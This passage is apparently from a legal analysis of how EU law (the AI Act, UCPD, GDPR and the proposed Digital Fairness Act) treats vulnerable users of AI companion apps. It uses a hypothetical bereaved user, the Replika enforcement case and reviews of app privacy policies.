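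### Why the AI Act's list leaves out loneliness

Article 5(1)(b) refers to "any" vulnerabilities, and the European Commission accepts that these can be emotional as well as cognitive or physical. But the vulnerability must be "due to" age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. In *The Many Meanings of Vulnerability in the AI Act*, Galli and Novelli (2024) also read this list as exhaustive.

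*Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) quotes an earlier, wider draft that covered any vulnerability of a person, "including" those linked to known or predicted personality traits. That wording would have suited AI companions well, since an app can infer from a few weeks of chat that someone is anxious or eager to please. The final text omits personality traits and replaces "including" with "due to". A company can therefore argue that the legislature considered psychological susceptibility and chose to leave it out.

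In paragraph 109 of its guidelines, the Commission reads "specific" as referring to a legal status or to membership of a vulnerable social or economic group, such as people in extreme poverty or ethnic minorities. Temporary unemployment, over-indebtedness and migration status may also qualify. The Commission excludes "grievances or loneliness" because anyone may experience them and they aren't specific in socio-economic terms. "Grievances" may be a slip for "grief", but the same reasoning would exclude grief too.

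There is a decent case for excluding loneliness. The ban protects people who are generally less able to recognise or resist exploitation. If loneliness qualified, a large share of an AI companion's customers would count as vulnerable, and the company could rarely tell when a customer had become lonely or stopped being lonely.

The Commission's reasons aren't fully consistent, though. Anyone can lose a job, too, yet if Lena had lost her job in January instead of a relative, she might be covered, even if she were less lonely as a result. The Act also uses the phrase "social *or* economic", while the Commission mostly writes "socio-economic", which leaves little room for a situation that is only social. Widowhood is a legal status and a social situation, and a court could include it without stretching the Act's wording.

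The Commission mentions that isolation can make manipulation of older people more effective. Oddly, this means an 80-year-old's loneliness may count as part of a vulnerability due to age, while the same loneliness in a 34-year-old doesn't.

*Social media dependency with the precision of an algorithm* criticises Article 5 for a "narrow and static" idea of vulnerability. The inclusion of temporary unemployment partly answers the charge that this idea is static, but the charge that it is narrow is harder to answer.

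### What a lonely adult has to prove instead

The Commission adds that Article 5(1)(a), the ban on manipulation, may still cover the exploitation of loneliness. But under point (a), a complainant must also prove that the system used a subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive technique and appreciably impaired the user's ability to make an informed decision.

Point (b) requires neither. In paragraph 113, the Commission explains that the people point (b) protects already have a reduced capacity to make such decisions and can't protect themselves as other adults might. A complainant still has to show a substantial effect on behaviour and significant harm, but not that the system weakened the person's judgment. That would help Lena considerably, since the company's best argument on material distortion is that she read one visible sentence and was free to ignore it.

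If both bans seem to apply, the Commission looks at the dominant aspect of the practice. An authority should use point (a) if the technique works on people regardless of any particular weakness, and should take account of its stronger effect on vulnerable users. It should use point (b) if the system targets a listed vulnerability. A guilt-inducing goodbye that every user receives therefore belongs under point (a), even if some of those users are disabled.

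### What counts as exploiting a vulnerability

The Commission defines exploitation as objectively making use of a vulnerability in a way that harms the person or someone else. "Objectively" suggests the company doesn't have to intend to exploit anyone. But it isn't exploitation just because vulnerable people use a product and come to harm.

For example, a system with biased training data may disadvantage poor people, but the Commission does not automatically treat this as exploitation, because nobody has targeted them. Its view changes if the provider knows that the system unlawfully discriminates and is likely to cause significant harm, and does nothing about it. In an example closer to an AI companion, a chatbot that holds personalised conversations with the general public detects discontent among users who are migrants and pushes them towards extremist violence. The Commission regards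 this as exploitation, although nobody built the chatbot for migrants.

Suppose a companion app's user has long-term depression, which would normally count as a disability. If the app sends her the same plea to stay that it sends everyone, it probably doesn't exploit her depression. If it retrieves a stored note about her illness and warns her, as she cancels, how bad the nights get when she is alone, it clearly does. The case is harder if the company sends everyone the same plea, learns from its figures that depressed users are far more likely to renew after reading it, and keeps it for that reason. The Commission's example of the biased system is a useful comparison, although it concerns unlawful discrimination.

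The weakness the app exploits also has to come from the listed source. If a wheelchair user is lonely because she has moved to a new city, an app that exploits her loneliness isn't exploiting a vulnerability due to her disability.

### The vulnerable group in consumer law

Where Article 5(3) of the UCPD applies, a court judges a sales practice from the perspective of the average member of a vulnerable group instead of the average consumer. The rest of the test for unfairness stays the same, and the article doesn't itself ban any practice.

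Article 5(3) applies to a practice that is likely to distort the behaviour "only" of the vulnerable group, so evidence that a practice fails on the average user can support a vulnerable user's claim. The company can cite De Freitas and colleagues' finding that a needy goodbye puts the average reader off. Lena can reply that Article 5(3) covers such a goodbye if it works only on people who are grieving and attached to the app. She would still need evidence that it does work on them.

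Grief could count as a vulnerability even though it isn't infirmity, age or credulity in the everyday sense. The Commission's 2021 guidance on the UCPD treats that list as open to vulnerabilities that depend on context, and the directive's recital introduces its examples with "such as". The guidance also uses "credulity" as a neutral term that covers people who are, for whatever reason, particularly open to influence by a certain practice. Under that definition, an intelligent and sceptical woman can be credulous towards one character at one time of her life. A court that prefers the ordinary meaning of the word could reasonably reject that conclusion.

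A complainant may not need Article 5(3). If a company directs a practice at a particular group, the UCPD makes that group's average member the benchmark. A company that advertises to people who have "nobody to talk to" is directing the practice at them, so the complainant doesn't have to show that they are infirm or credulous.

The law firm Osborne Clarke sets out the argument that these tools are flexible enough and that a new benchmark would make it unclear which standard applies. This is partly right for companions. The tools can cover someone like Lena, but only through non-binding guidance or a broad reading of an old-fashioned word.

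### Misfortune in the Digital Fairness Act

Article 5(3) of the proposal would write this point into the legislation. Sibony and colleagues welcome it as recognition that vulnerability can result from personal circumstances as well as from categories such as age. The text is narrower than that description. The EU Internet Law & Policy Blog quotes the new ground as a "specific misfortune or circumstance of such gravity as to impair the consumer's judgment", a phrase borrowed from the UCPD's rules on aggressive practices.

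A recent death in the family is plainly a misfortune. Loneliness might be a "circumstance", but ordinary loneliness would often not be grave enough. The complainant would also have to show impaired judgment, which Article 5(1)(b) of the AI Act does not require of the people it protects. A bereaved customer who manages her job and bills well could find it difficult, and perhaps insulting, to argue that her judgment was impaired.

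The change from "infirmity" to "disability" could remove some protection. EU law generally limits "disability" to long-term impairments, so a few months of severe anxiety might count as an infirmity but not a disability. Under the new text, a customer with such anxiety would have to rely on the misfortune ground and meet its gravity requirement.

Some academics wanted the law to go much further. The DSA Observatory (2026) proposed a duty of "digital professional diligence", under which exploiting a consumer's digital vulnerability would itself be a breach. The European Commission instead kept the existing general clause. According to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, the preferred option in the Commission's impact assessment included a general ban on personalised advertising that exploits vulnerabilities, but Article 12 of the proposal contains no such ban.

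Article 13 protects vulnerable adults, but only on price. It would forbid personalised pricing based on profiling that is reasonably likely to cause harm, if the trader knows "with reasonable certainty" that the consumer is vulnerable or a minor. An app could break this rule by quoting Lena €110 because her profile showed how attached she was, but not by pleading with her while charging the usual €70.

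### Vulnerability in data protection law

Recital 75 of the GDPR lists the processing of vulnerable people's data among the risks that a controller must consider, and Article 35 requires a data protection impact assessment where a high risk is likely. In guidelines from 2017, the EU's data protection authorities list such processing as one of nine signs of high risk and generally expect an assessment when two are present. They explain vulnerability by the imbalance of power between the person and the controller, and their examples include patients, older people and employees.

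A companion app will usually show at least two other signs, because it handles sensitive data and uses new technology. The company behind Lena's app should therefore have assessed the risks to lonely and bereaved users before launch, whether or not Lena herself was vulnerable when she signed up.

Malgieri and Niklas (2020) argue that the GDPR's approach suits the idea of "layered" vulnerability, in which people can be vulnerable to different degrees and for several reasons at once. They apply this idea to both consent and impact assessments. It comes from a longer dispute about what vulnerability is.

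### Labels, layers and design

The law has traditionally treated vulnerability as a matter of group membership. DiPaola and Calo, in *Socio-Digital Vulnerability*, call this approach binary because a person either has the protected status or doesn't. It is fairly easy to apply, because authorities can usually establish someone's age or disability.

DiPaola and Calo use Replika to show that this approach can miss vulnerable people who fit no legal category. In February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered Replika's developer, Luka, to stop collecting Italian users' data, mainly out of concern for minors. Apparently in response, Luka stopped its chatbots from having erotic conversations with anyone. Some adults who had formed romantic attachments to their characters were devastated, and the company posted information about suicide prevention. It later restored the feature for users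 who had come to rely on it.

Martha Fineman, a US legal theorist, treats vulnerability as the rule rather than the exception. In a 2008 article that Galli and Novelli quote, she traces it to having a body, which brings an "ever-present possibility of harm, injury, and misfortune" that people can reduce but never remove. *Human vulnerability in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Oxford University Press, 2024) adds that people rely on families, social structures and the state, and that this reliance exposes them to imbalances of power. Someone who relies on an AI companion every night also depends on the company that provides it.

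The bioethicist Florencia Luna describes vulnerability as "layers, not labels". In Galli and Novelli's summary of her view, a layer may come from a lack of knowledge, a violation of rights, a temporary situation or a personal characteristic, and layers can overlap. Lena's grief is one layer, her panic attacks another, and the loss of her friend a third. An assessor can ask which layers the company knew about, which it used and which it helped to create.

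Ryan Calo's earlier work on digital markets is about how companies detect consumers' weaknesses. Shops have long exploited weaknesses that most people share, such as the tendency to see $9.99 as much less than $10, but a company with enough data can look for the weaknesses of one particular customer. Natali Helberger and co-authors (2021) attribute the problem to the structure of digital markets, where the seller holds the data and also designs the setting where the consumer chooses. They use the term "digital vulnerability" and argue that every consumer is susceptible to that power, including the well-educated and the careful.

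DiPaola and Calo add that a design can make people vulnerable who weren't before. They distinguish interference with people's decisions, with their social relationships and with their sense of who they are. They also separate the wrong of taking advantage of vulnerable people from the wrong of making people vulnerable in order to do so. None of the provisions in the table forbids the second wrong as such, so someone complaining about a companion has to look to other rules, such as the AI Act's ban on manipulation, if a manipulative technique produced the dependence, or the proposed rules on addictive design.

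Two articles apply these theories to the AI Act. Rebrean and Malgieri's *Vulnerability in the EU AI Act* (2025) develops what Leiden University (2025) describes as a multi-layered reading of the Act's scattered references to vulnerability. Galli and Novelli argue that all interaction between people and AI involves vulnerability to varying degrees, and that "specific social situation" in Article 5(1)(b) could include it. The Commission's guidelines, published after they wrote, leave little room for this reading. It would also leave the word "specific" with no effect, since every conversation with an AI system would count as a specific social situation.

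### When a company should have known

When the EU adopted the UCPD in 2005, most traders knew their customers only as groups, and Article 5(3) reflects that. An AI companion company, by contrast, may hold a dated record of the nights when a particular user was most distressed, even if no employee has read it. Whether the company "knew" of the distress depends on the standard in Article 5(3).

Article 5(3) requires only that the company could reasonably have been expected to foresee the vulnerability. A company that markets friendship to lonely people, or asks about mental health at sign-up as Replika does, can foresee from the first day that some of its users will be grieving. The complainant doesn't need her own chat history to show this. The group may also be easier to identify than in 2005, because the company could search its stored notes for users who have mentioned a death, though that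 search would need a basis in data protection law.

The UCPD's rule on misfortunes in aggressive practices is stricter, because the trader must be aware of the misfortune. The position of the information in the company's system could decide the point:

- If the user mentioned a death once and the message lies in an old chat log, a court may well find that the company was not aware of it.
- If the software saved a note such as "father died in January" for later use, awareness is much more plausible.
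- If the software put that note in front of the model as the user was cancelling, and the model used it in its reply, the company should not be able to plead ignorance. Otherwise, a trader could avoid the rule by automating its sales talk.

Vulnerability that develops during use leaves different evidence. The company can see, without reading any messages, that a user has gone from 20 minutes a night to two hours. This increase doesn't prove dependence, since the user might be on holiday or learning a language, but it gives the company a reason to look further, particularly if the extra use is around 3 a.m.

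The Embassy of Good Science's policy brief "Ethical challenges of AI companions" summarises recommendations that companies identify users who become vulnerable over time, monitor patterns across conversations, and add "friction" such as reflective prompts and breaks. If these measures became normal in the industry, a company that had none would find it harder to argue that it couldn't have foreseen the problem.

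By contrast, the Digital Fairness Act's rules on profiling (Articles 12 and 13) don't require traders to process additional data to find out whether a consumer is a minor or vulnerable. An ordinary web shop can therefore lawfully remain unaware. A companion company has a weaker excuse, because it has usually already collected that information to make the character seem attentive.

### If everyone is vulnerable

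One objection to the wider theories is that a category containing everybody gives no one special protection. Transformative Private Law's *Vulnerability* warns that the concept is becoming less precise and can hide real differences in disadvantage. It says vulnerability is inadequate as the only criterion for choosing which groups deserve more protection, but still useful as a reminder of how much consumers differ.

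This is a strong objection to basing a ban on universal vulnerability, because an authority that fines a company needs to say how the users it exploited differed from others. The objection is much weaker against situational vulnerability, because a legal test can require that the user suffered a particular misfortune of a certain gravity and that the company made use of it. The UCPD's rule on aggressive practices already works this way without listing any groups. For example, most adults will be bereaved at some point, but few are grieving when a company asks them to renew.

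Protecting lonely users can also be paternalistic. Grieving adults can decide for themselves how to spend their evenings, and there is some evidence that companions relieve loneliness. If the law treated every lonely user as incapable of judging, a cautious company might turn them away or make its characters cold, as Luka did in 2023. It therefore matters whether a rule restricts the company or the user. Banning a company from using a relative's death to sell Lena a subscription would take nothing worthwhile from her, but capping her use at half an hour a night for her own good would.

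The privacy objection is more practical. The Centre for Information Policy Leadership's *The DFA Vulnerability Paradox* (2026), published six months before the proposal, argues that rules on vulnerability are redundant and harm privacy. A company that must treat vulnerable people differently has to find out who they are, which means inferring more about their health and state of mind. The Centre also points out that the GDPR already protects children specifically and restricts the use of sensitive data.

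The redundancy argument is only partly convincing, because a companion can say "I'll be lonely without you" without using any sensitive data, so restricting that data doesn't stop the pressure. The argument about inference is better, because monitoring that would reveal a user's growing dependence is also surveillance of her private life, and a sales team could use the same figures to time an offer.

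The simplest answer is to remove the worst tactics for everyone. A company that never pleads with departing customers, as seems to be the case with Flourish, doesn't need to know which of them are grieving. This won't work for every feature. A character that remembers a dead parent's favourite song may comfort one user and keep another from sleeping, and a company can't tell the two users apart without paying some attention to how they are doing.

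### Lena at sign-up and in week 6

| Test | At sign-up | In week 6 |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 5(1)(b) | Not vulnerable: she is 34, has no known disability, and grief falls outside the list on the Commission's reading | Probably still not, unless her panic attacks amount to a disability |
| UCPD, Article 5(3) | Doubtful: a court would have to accept grief as a ground, and the company could foresee it only from its marketing or sign-up questions | Arguable: the company also holds her messages about panic attacks and a record of her hours |
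| GDPR | The risk assessment should have covered users like her | The same, with a greater imbalance and health data now in the company's hands |
| Digital Fairness Act proposal, Article 5(3) | Possible, if her bereavement had impaired her judgment | More likely, because the nightly use and lost friendship are further evidence of impairment |

Lena could have a disability in the legal sense even without a diagnosis. The AI Act defines disability as a long-term impairment that, together with various barriers, may hinder someone's full participation in society. In *HK Danmark* (2013), an employment case, the Court of Justice held that even a curable illness can be a disability if it causes a long-term limitation. If Lena has had panic attacks for years and avoids trains and crowded shops because of them, she may qualify. She would then have to show that the app made use of that condition. Her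 messages about panic attacks would matter most if the app had brought them up when she tried to leave.

Under the UCPD, she would do best to describe the group as people who have recently lost someone and confide in a companion every night. That description is specific enough for the company to recognise the group, and she wouldn't have to call herself infirm. The facts don't show whether she told the app about the death. If she didn't, she would have to rely on the panic attacks and the hours of use, and the company could say it saw an anxious customer who enjoyed the product.

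Success on this point would change the benchmark, but the court would still have to find that one sentence was likely to change the decision of an average member of that group. Her renewal is some evidence of this, and similar renewals by other bereaved users would be stronger evidence.

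## Deciding whether a user's consent to data use is valid

The best evidence that the company knew Lena was vulnerable is the record of what she told its app. The company may not have been entitled to keep that record, let alone use it to train a model or choose advertisements. If Lena complains, the company will probably say she agreed, so an assessor has to establish what she agreed to.

### Contract, data consent and agreement to be influenced

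National contract law determines whether Lena's subscription binds her and whether she owes the €70. The contract matters to data protection mainly because the company needs some of her data to perform it.

Consenting to data processing is a separate act from accepting a contract. The GDPR requires a statement or a clear affirmative action, so silence, a pre-ticked box or continued use of the app isn't enough. The company must be able to prove that the user consented. Ticking a single box marked "I accept the terms and the privacy policy" may form a contract, but it isn't valid consent to every use of the user's data that the policy mentions.

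Agreement to be influenced falls under the AI Act. In paragraph 130 of its guidelines on prohibited practices, the European Commission says that a system that teaches a language through subliminal techniques isn't manipulative if it discloses them and the learner freely chooses to use it. Under paragraph 132, psychological treatment or physical rehabilitation may include subliminal techniques if the practitioner follows the law and medical standards, including by obtaining explicit consent. The medical example doesn't cover a companion sold as a friend, but the language example could. For instance, Lena could ask the app to nag her about going to bed once the company had explained how the nagging works.

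Such an agreement covers only influence that the user knows about and wants. Someone who wants to be cheered up in the evening hasn't agreed to be made to feel guilty when she cancels, and it is hard to imagine a company asking her to agree to that. Her agreement also doesn't waive the AI Act's ban. It helps the company show that it was persuading her openly, but not if the company hid the likely effects.

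### Matching each purpose to a legal basis

An assessor lists the company's purposes for using data, matches each one to a legal basis in Article 6 of the GDPR, and checks whether the data falls into a special category under Article 9. "Providing and improving our services" is too broad to count as one purpose, so replying to users, remembering their conversations, training models and advertising must each be listed separately.

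Of the six legal bases, contract, consent and legitimate interests are the three that are realistic for most of what a companion does. The Court of Justice examined all three in *Meta Platforms* (C-252/21, July 2023). Germany's competition authority had forbidden Meta to combine Facebook users' data with data about their activity on other sites and apps without their consent, and Meta challenged the ban in court.

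A company can rely on a contract to justify processing personal data only if the processing is "objectively indispensable" to an integral part of what it owes the user. The Court accepted that personalised content may be useful to Facebook's users, but doubted that it is necessary for a social network, since Meta could offer an equivalent service without personalisation.

To rely on legitimate interests, a company must identify a lawful interest, show that the processing is necessary for it, and weigh that interest against the user's interests and rights. Users' reasonable expectations count in this balance. The Court held that Facebook's users could not reasonably expect personalised advertising without their consent, even though the service was free. It also doubted that Meta's interest in improving its product could outweigh users' rights, given the scale of the processing.

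Under these tests, a legal basis that covers replying to a user may not cover training. The software can't answer Lena's message without processing it, so the contract covers the reply. But the model already worked when she subscribed, and her service would be the same if the company left her chats out of the next round of training. Including them mainly benefits the company and its future users. Training therefore needs consent or legitimate interests as its basis. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), in which the national authorities work together, took a similar view of service improvement in guidelines from 2019.

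Article 9 also prohibits processing data about health, sex life, beliefs and similar matters unless an exception applies, and neither contract nor legitimate interests is among the exceptions. Even if a company's contract with Lena gives it a legal basis for answering her message about her panic attacks, it still needs an exception, which in practice is usually her explicit consent.

*Meta Platforms* makes Article 9's prohibition hard to avoid. The Court held that data can fall under Article 9 even if it is inaccurate, and even if the company wasn't trying to obtain sensitive information. If a company collects data together and can't separate it, one sensitive item brings the whole set under the prohibition. One message about a panic attack could therefore bring six weeks of chat logs under Article 9 if the company can't separate the messages.

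Lena also talks about other people. The friend she stopped seeing never signed up, and neither Lena's contract nor her consent covers the friend's data. The company would have to rely on legitimate interests to process what Lena says about the friend. If Lena mentions the friend's depression, the company has no obvious exception under Article 9. Every chatbot and email service has a similar problem, but companions make it more likely because people tend to talk to a confidant about the people in their lives.

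### Whether the user can refuse

Consent is free only if the user can refuse or withdraw it without detriment. In *Meta Platforms*, the Court held that users must be able to use the service even if they refuse data uses that the contract doesn't require. The company must offer them an equivalent alternative, for an appropriate fee if necessary. Meta's dominant position didn't rule out valid consent, but it was an important factor in deciding whether users had a real choice.

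A small companion company has no such dominance, and Lena could easily download a rival app, but she couldn't take the character or their weeks of shared history with her. If refusing to let the company train on her chats meant losing that character, her consent would not be free. The option of charging a fee would help the company little, because Lena already pays.

If a user switches off memory and the character no longer asks about her sister, that loss follows from the choice itself and isn't a penalty. Removing the character's voice or resetting its personality as well would be a penalty. The message "The app will no longer recall earlier chats" gives the user information, while "So you want me to forget us?" uses a relationship that the company controls to pressure her to keep sharing her data.

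SciencesPo's DIGILAW Clinique and BEUC go further and ask whether someone who is distraught, or under the constant influence of dark patterns, can consent to such a service at all. Their concern about dark patterns is well founded, since a company can't rely on consent it obtained through misleading design. Distress alone is a poor ground for a general rule, which would stop grieving adults from agreeing to the companion memory that many of them want. The GDPR contains no presumption that they can't decide. An assessor can learn more from when and how the company asked for consent. A request at 3 a.m., just after a message about a racing heart, is much more doubtful than the same request on a settings page.

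### Unpredictable topics and unspoken conclusions

Consent has to be specific about purposes, not topics, so users can give specific consent without knowing in advance everything they will tell a companion. "Keep notes on what I say so that the character can refer to them later" is specific enough to understand and refuse. It doesn't cover using the same notes to decide when to offer an upgrade. If the company later turns its friend character into a mental health coach, it has changed the purpose and should ask again.

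Informed consent is harder because the system may infer things the user never said. Suppose it records "probable anxiety disorder" after Lena describes her racing heart. That conclusion is her personal data. In *Nowak* (2017), the Court held that an examiner's comments on a candidate's answers were the candidate's personal data, and a system's assessment of a user is similar. The conclusion is also health data. In *Lindenapotheke* (2024), the Court treated orders for pharmacy medicines as health data, even though the customer might have been buying them for someone else.

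A consent screen that mentions only "what you tell us" therefore doesn't cover the note about a disorder. The company has to explain that the software draws conclusions about the user, most clearly by listing them on a page where the user can correct or delete each one. Paradot did nearly the opposite when it put its memories behind an upgrade offer. But finding a diagnosis on such a page may frighten the user, so it is often better for the software not to draw that conclusion.

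### Health and sex in conversation

Luka, the company behind Replika, has argued that users explicitly consent to the processing of sensitive data when they share it spontaneously. It also said that, because users volunteer these details, it did not collect special category data. Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, records both arguments in its decision on the app, *Provvedimento del 10 aprile 2025* (2025).

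Lena's message describes her evening, so it isn't explicit consent, which requires an express statement of agreement to a particular use of data. The argument that it is consent has some appeal, since a person who types "I had a panic attack" to a chatbot obviously wants the chatbot to read it. But Lena hasn't said that the company may store the message for a year, infer a disorder from it or send it to the supplier of the language model. Nor has she made the information public, which would be another exception, because she thought she was talking in private.

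Character.AI's privacy policy instead tells users "please do not include any sensitive personal information in your interactions", according to SciencesPo's DIGILAW Clinique and BEUC. The policy also lets the company share sensitive information with third parties for a business purpose, though not with advertisers. The two organisations object that this shifts the risk onto the user. The request is also quite implausible on a service with a "therapist" character. A company that invites users to disclose sensitive information can't avoid Article 9 by telling them not to in its privacy policy.

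A workable system would ask at sign-up, in a separate question, whether the app may process health and sexual details to reply. It would ask again before saving any of them. If a user refuses but then mentions her panic attacks, the software must still read the message to detect that it concerns health. The GDPR does not clearly resolve this problem, but a company that reads such a message, gives a short reply and stores nothing is in a far better legal position than one that keeps the whole log.

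### How far withdrawal reaches

A user may withdraw consent at any time, and withdrawing must be as easy as giving it. Withdrawal stops further processing based on that consent but doesn't make earlier processing unlawful. The user can also have the data erased unless the company has another legal ground for keeping it.

A disclosure to a companion app may exist at once as the original message, a saved note, an embedding used to find old passages, an inference, and perhaps a copy held by the model's supplier. Deleting the visible message leaves the rest in place. An assessor can test this by withdrawing consent, waiting a few days and then asking about the subject in a new chat. If the character brings up a detail from the disclosure, such as a dead relative's song, the deletion has failed. If it doesn't, the company may still have the data, so the assessor also needs to send an access request.

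Lena's data is hardest to erase from a trained model, because training spreads the influence of a conversation over billions of numerical values and leaves no entry for her that an engineer could remove. The company could retrain the model without her chats, at considerable cost, or add a filter that blocks certain outputs, which hides the data without erasing it. SciencesPo's DIGILAW Clinique and BEUC regard language models as a challenge to the whole right to erasure.

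How serious this is depends on whether anyone could extract personal data from the model. In a December 2024 opinion, the EDPB accepted that a model trained on personal data can count as anonymous if the likelihood of extracting that data, or obtaining it through questions, is insignificant. A withdrawal of consent then doesn't have to extend to the model. If the model can still reproduce Lena's story, it contains her data and the GDPR continues to apply to it.

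The simplest precaution is to store memories as notes and not train on them. A company that wants to train on chats could wait a month or two before using them, so that users who change their minds can withdraw their chats first.

### The Replika case

The order that stopped Luka from processing Italian users' data on 2 February 2023 was provisional. Besides the risks to children, the Garante was worried about replies that conflicted with the protection that vulnerable people should have. Luka blocked access from Italy. On 22 June 2023, the authority suspended the order on six conditions:

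- an updated privacy policy that users see before they register
- an age gate on every registration page
- a waiting period, so that a child whom the app has turned away can't simply enter another date of birth
- an easy way for users to object and to access, correct or erase their data
- a plan for keeping under-18s out
- a plan for letting users report inappropriate content

Luka told the authority that its legal basis for using data was the contract for conversations and legitimate interests for developing its model. It developed the model with users' reactions, ratings and snippets of conversation, after removing names and other identifiers and shuffling the snippets. It said that this work therefore used no personal data. But removing identifiers from a conversation is itself a use of personal data, and a snippet about an unusual death may identify someone even without a name.

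Luka also claimed to have an establishment in the Netherlands, which would have put the Dutch authority in charge. It gave no name or address for it, and the Garante rejected the claim and kept the case. When the Garante sent formal allegations in February 2024, Luka didn't reply or ask for a hearing. The Garante therefore reached its findings without a formal defence from Luka, which makes them a somewhat weaker guide to a contested case.

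The decision of 10 April 2025 assessed the app as it had been on 2 February 2023 and found three groups of breaches.

**Legal basis.** Luka's privacy policy stated that the company processed data where this was necessary for the service, where users had consented, or where the law otherwise authorised it. The policy didn't link any of these grounds to a particular use and gave no legal basis for developing the model. Luka later supplied an impact assessment that named legitimate interests as a legal basis, but the document was undated and contained no balancing test.

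The privacy notice was available only in English, gave no storage periods, and didn't distinguish between using data for conversations and using it for model development. It also had misleading passages about transfers to the United States and automated decisions.

**Age checks.** Luka offered the service only to adults, but asked new users for just a name, an email address and their gender. The chatbot continued the conversation even when users said they were minors. The Garante dropped a related charge about children's consent because Luka did not offer the service to children.

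In a press release of 19 May 2025, *AI*, the Garante announced a €5 million fine and a new investigation into how Luka trained its model. It also ordered Luka to correct the remaining faults within 30 days. For example, users could still change their date of birth after registering and get round the waiting period with a private browser window and another email address.

Luka appealed, and the Garante's website still listed the case as pending in May 2026. No judgment on the appeal or result of the second investigation appears to be public.

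In this case, the Garante found that Luka had failed to identify its legal basis for each use of users' data. It did not rule that companions have no lawful basis for using that data, although people sometimes cite the case for that. By February 2024, Luka had rewritten its policy to list the legal bases, and the Garante accepted that this corrected the failure. The Garante expressly left open whether contract and legitimate interests were valid bases for these uses.

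The same authority fined Character.AI's operator €158,000 on 3 July 2026, according to *Italy*, an entry in Digital Policy Alert's register of digital regulation. The articles it lists concern transparency, default settings, the impact assessment and the lack of an EU representative. Article 6 isn't among them, so this decision doesn't settle the question either.

### What the companies' privacy policies disclose

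In July 2026, researchers at Trinity College Dublin published a legal review of the five apps in which they had earlier counted dark patterns. The AI Accountability Lab's *AI Companions* (2026) reports faults in all of them:

| App | Main problems in its policies |
|---|---|
| Replika | Treats training as necessary for the contract; bases marketing on consent, then describes it as an opt-out |
| Linky | Allows use for "any purpose"; also suggests that the contract requires training |
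| Nomi | Allows use for "any purpose"; doesn't mention transfers abroad |
| Paradot | Refers vaguely to learning from interactions; doesn't explain how to control tracking |
| HiWaifu | Leaves unclear whether third parties receive conversations; doesn't mention transfers abroad |

The phrase "any purpose" is the clearest fault, because the GDPR requires companies to specify their purposes when they collect data. Replika's "opt-out" is less clearly a fault. It could mean that the company assumes consent until the user objects, which would make the consent invalid, or it could be careless wording for withdrawing consent.

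Replika's stated legal basis for training has changed. In 2023, Luka told the Garante that it relied on legitimate interests, but the policy that the AI Accountability Lab reviewed cites contractual necessity. The change disadvantages users, because they have a right to object to processing based on legitimate interests but not to processing based on a contract. Relying on contractual necessity for training is also hard to reconcile with *Meta Platforms*.

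None of the five companies is based in the EU, and the reviewers found an EU representative only for Replika. Several apps' terms or policies name the law of California, Maryland or Singapore as the governing law. These clauses can't override the GDPR, but they may well discourage users from relying on their rights.

The reviewers call these breaches clear and immediately actionable. That is fair for missing information, which anyone can check by reading the policy. It is less certain for the use of data, because what a company does with data may differ from what its policy tells users. The reviewers are also too generous about enforcement when they describe the Garante as satisfied with Replika's changes, since the authority had found several continuing faults in 2025.

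### Do most companions lack a lawful basis?

*Companionship without privacy*, an article written soon after the *Meta Platforms* judgment, makes the broadest case against the industry. It examines the legal bases in turn and concludes that most AI companions are unlawful under the GDPR.

On this view, contract is not a valid legal basis for using data to personalise the chatbot, because Replika could offer both its free and its paid versions without personalisation. Consent is the only possible basis for tracking users, profiling their interests, sharing their data with advertisers and using sensitive details, but most of the companies never ask for it. The companies also can't rely on legitimate interests to train on users' feedback, because users don't know what happens to their ratings and can't opt out, and because the companies take more of the chat than they need.

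Most of this argument is convincing for advertising, sensitive data and training as companies have usually done it, but it is weaker for memory. The Court doubted that personalised content was necessary for Facebook, because an equivalent service could work without it. A companion that can't remember past conversations is hardly equivalent to one that can, and Character.AI used to advertise characters that would "remember you". Under the EDPB's 2019 guidelines, personalisation can also be an essential part of some services if users would expect it. A company that sells memory as a feature therefore has a decent argument that its contract with the user covers it.

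However, the contract covers only the data needed to keep the promise to remember Lena. A note that her sister is called Ana probably qualifies. A permanent copy of every message is harder to justify, and a score for how likely she is to renew is unrelated to remembering her.

The other reply is that a well-designed memory control can supply valid consent where a contract can't. The app might propose a note, such as "Remember that your father died in January?", and save it only if the user says yes. She would see what the company wanted to keep and why, and if she refused, the only consequence would be that the app didn't save the note. For a health detail, saying yes could count as explicit consent if the question clearly stated how the detail would be used.

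Such a control has drawbacks. People soon tire of questions and press "yes" without reading, and a prompt about a father's death could be cruel in the middle of a conversation about him. Collecting the proposed notes for a weekly review would help with both problems. For the user to have a real choice, memory must also stay off until they turn it on, and the character must not plead with them to do so. None of this is technically demanding, which makes it harder for a company to claim that lawful memory is impossible.

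Training can also have a lawful basis, but a company must do more to establish one. *Companionship without privacy* recommends a general opt-out and the removal of details such as addresses, birth dates and occupations that could together identify someone. With these measures, a clear notice and no special category data, a company could make a reasonable case for relying on legitimate interests. Reliably filtering out information about health and sex would remove much of what people say to a companion, so some companies may have little useful material left.

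### The Digital Omnibus and the GDPR

A pending amendment to the GDPR could make training easier to justify. It is part of the European Commission's Digital Omnibus package of November 2025 (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining Digital Omnibus*). The part of the package that amends the AI Act became law in July 2026.

The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced the member states' negotiating position on 21 October 2026. According to KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026), a new GDPR article would state that companies may rely on legitimate interests, without asking for consent, to process personal data for developing and operating AI. Many companies already claim this basis for training, so the article would mainly remove doubt about it. White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* reports that the Council also kept the GDPR's existing definition of personal data.

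Member states have agreed only on their negotiating position on the change, but *AI*, a press release from the privacy group noyb, describes them as having passed it and calls it "digital expropriation". Parliament expects to settle its own position in February 2027, and talks between the institutions will follow. Ströbele Romero (2026), in *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co*, found the political groups in Parliament still far apart in early October.

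Even if the Council's version became law, Article 9 would still protect the health data that companion companies collect, because legitimate interests are a basis under Article 6. The Commission's original proposal included a limited exemption for sensitive data that remains in AI training material despite efforts to keep it out. A company that asks new users about their mental health would struggle to rely on that exemption, because it collects the answers deliberately.

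### Lena's data, purpose by purpose

| Purpose | Most plausible legal basis | For the panic attacks and other health data | What an assessor checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running the account and taking payment | Contract | Not needed | Whether the company collects more than billing requires |
| Replying within a chat | Contract | Explicit consent | Whether it asked a separate question about health |
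| Remembering across chats | Contract, if it sold the app as one that remembers; otherwise consent | Explicit consent | Whether she can see, delete and switch off memories and keep the character |
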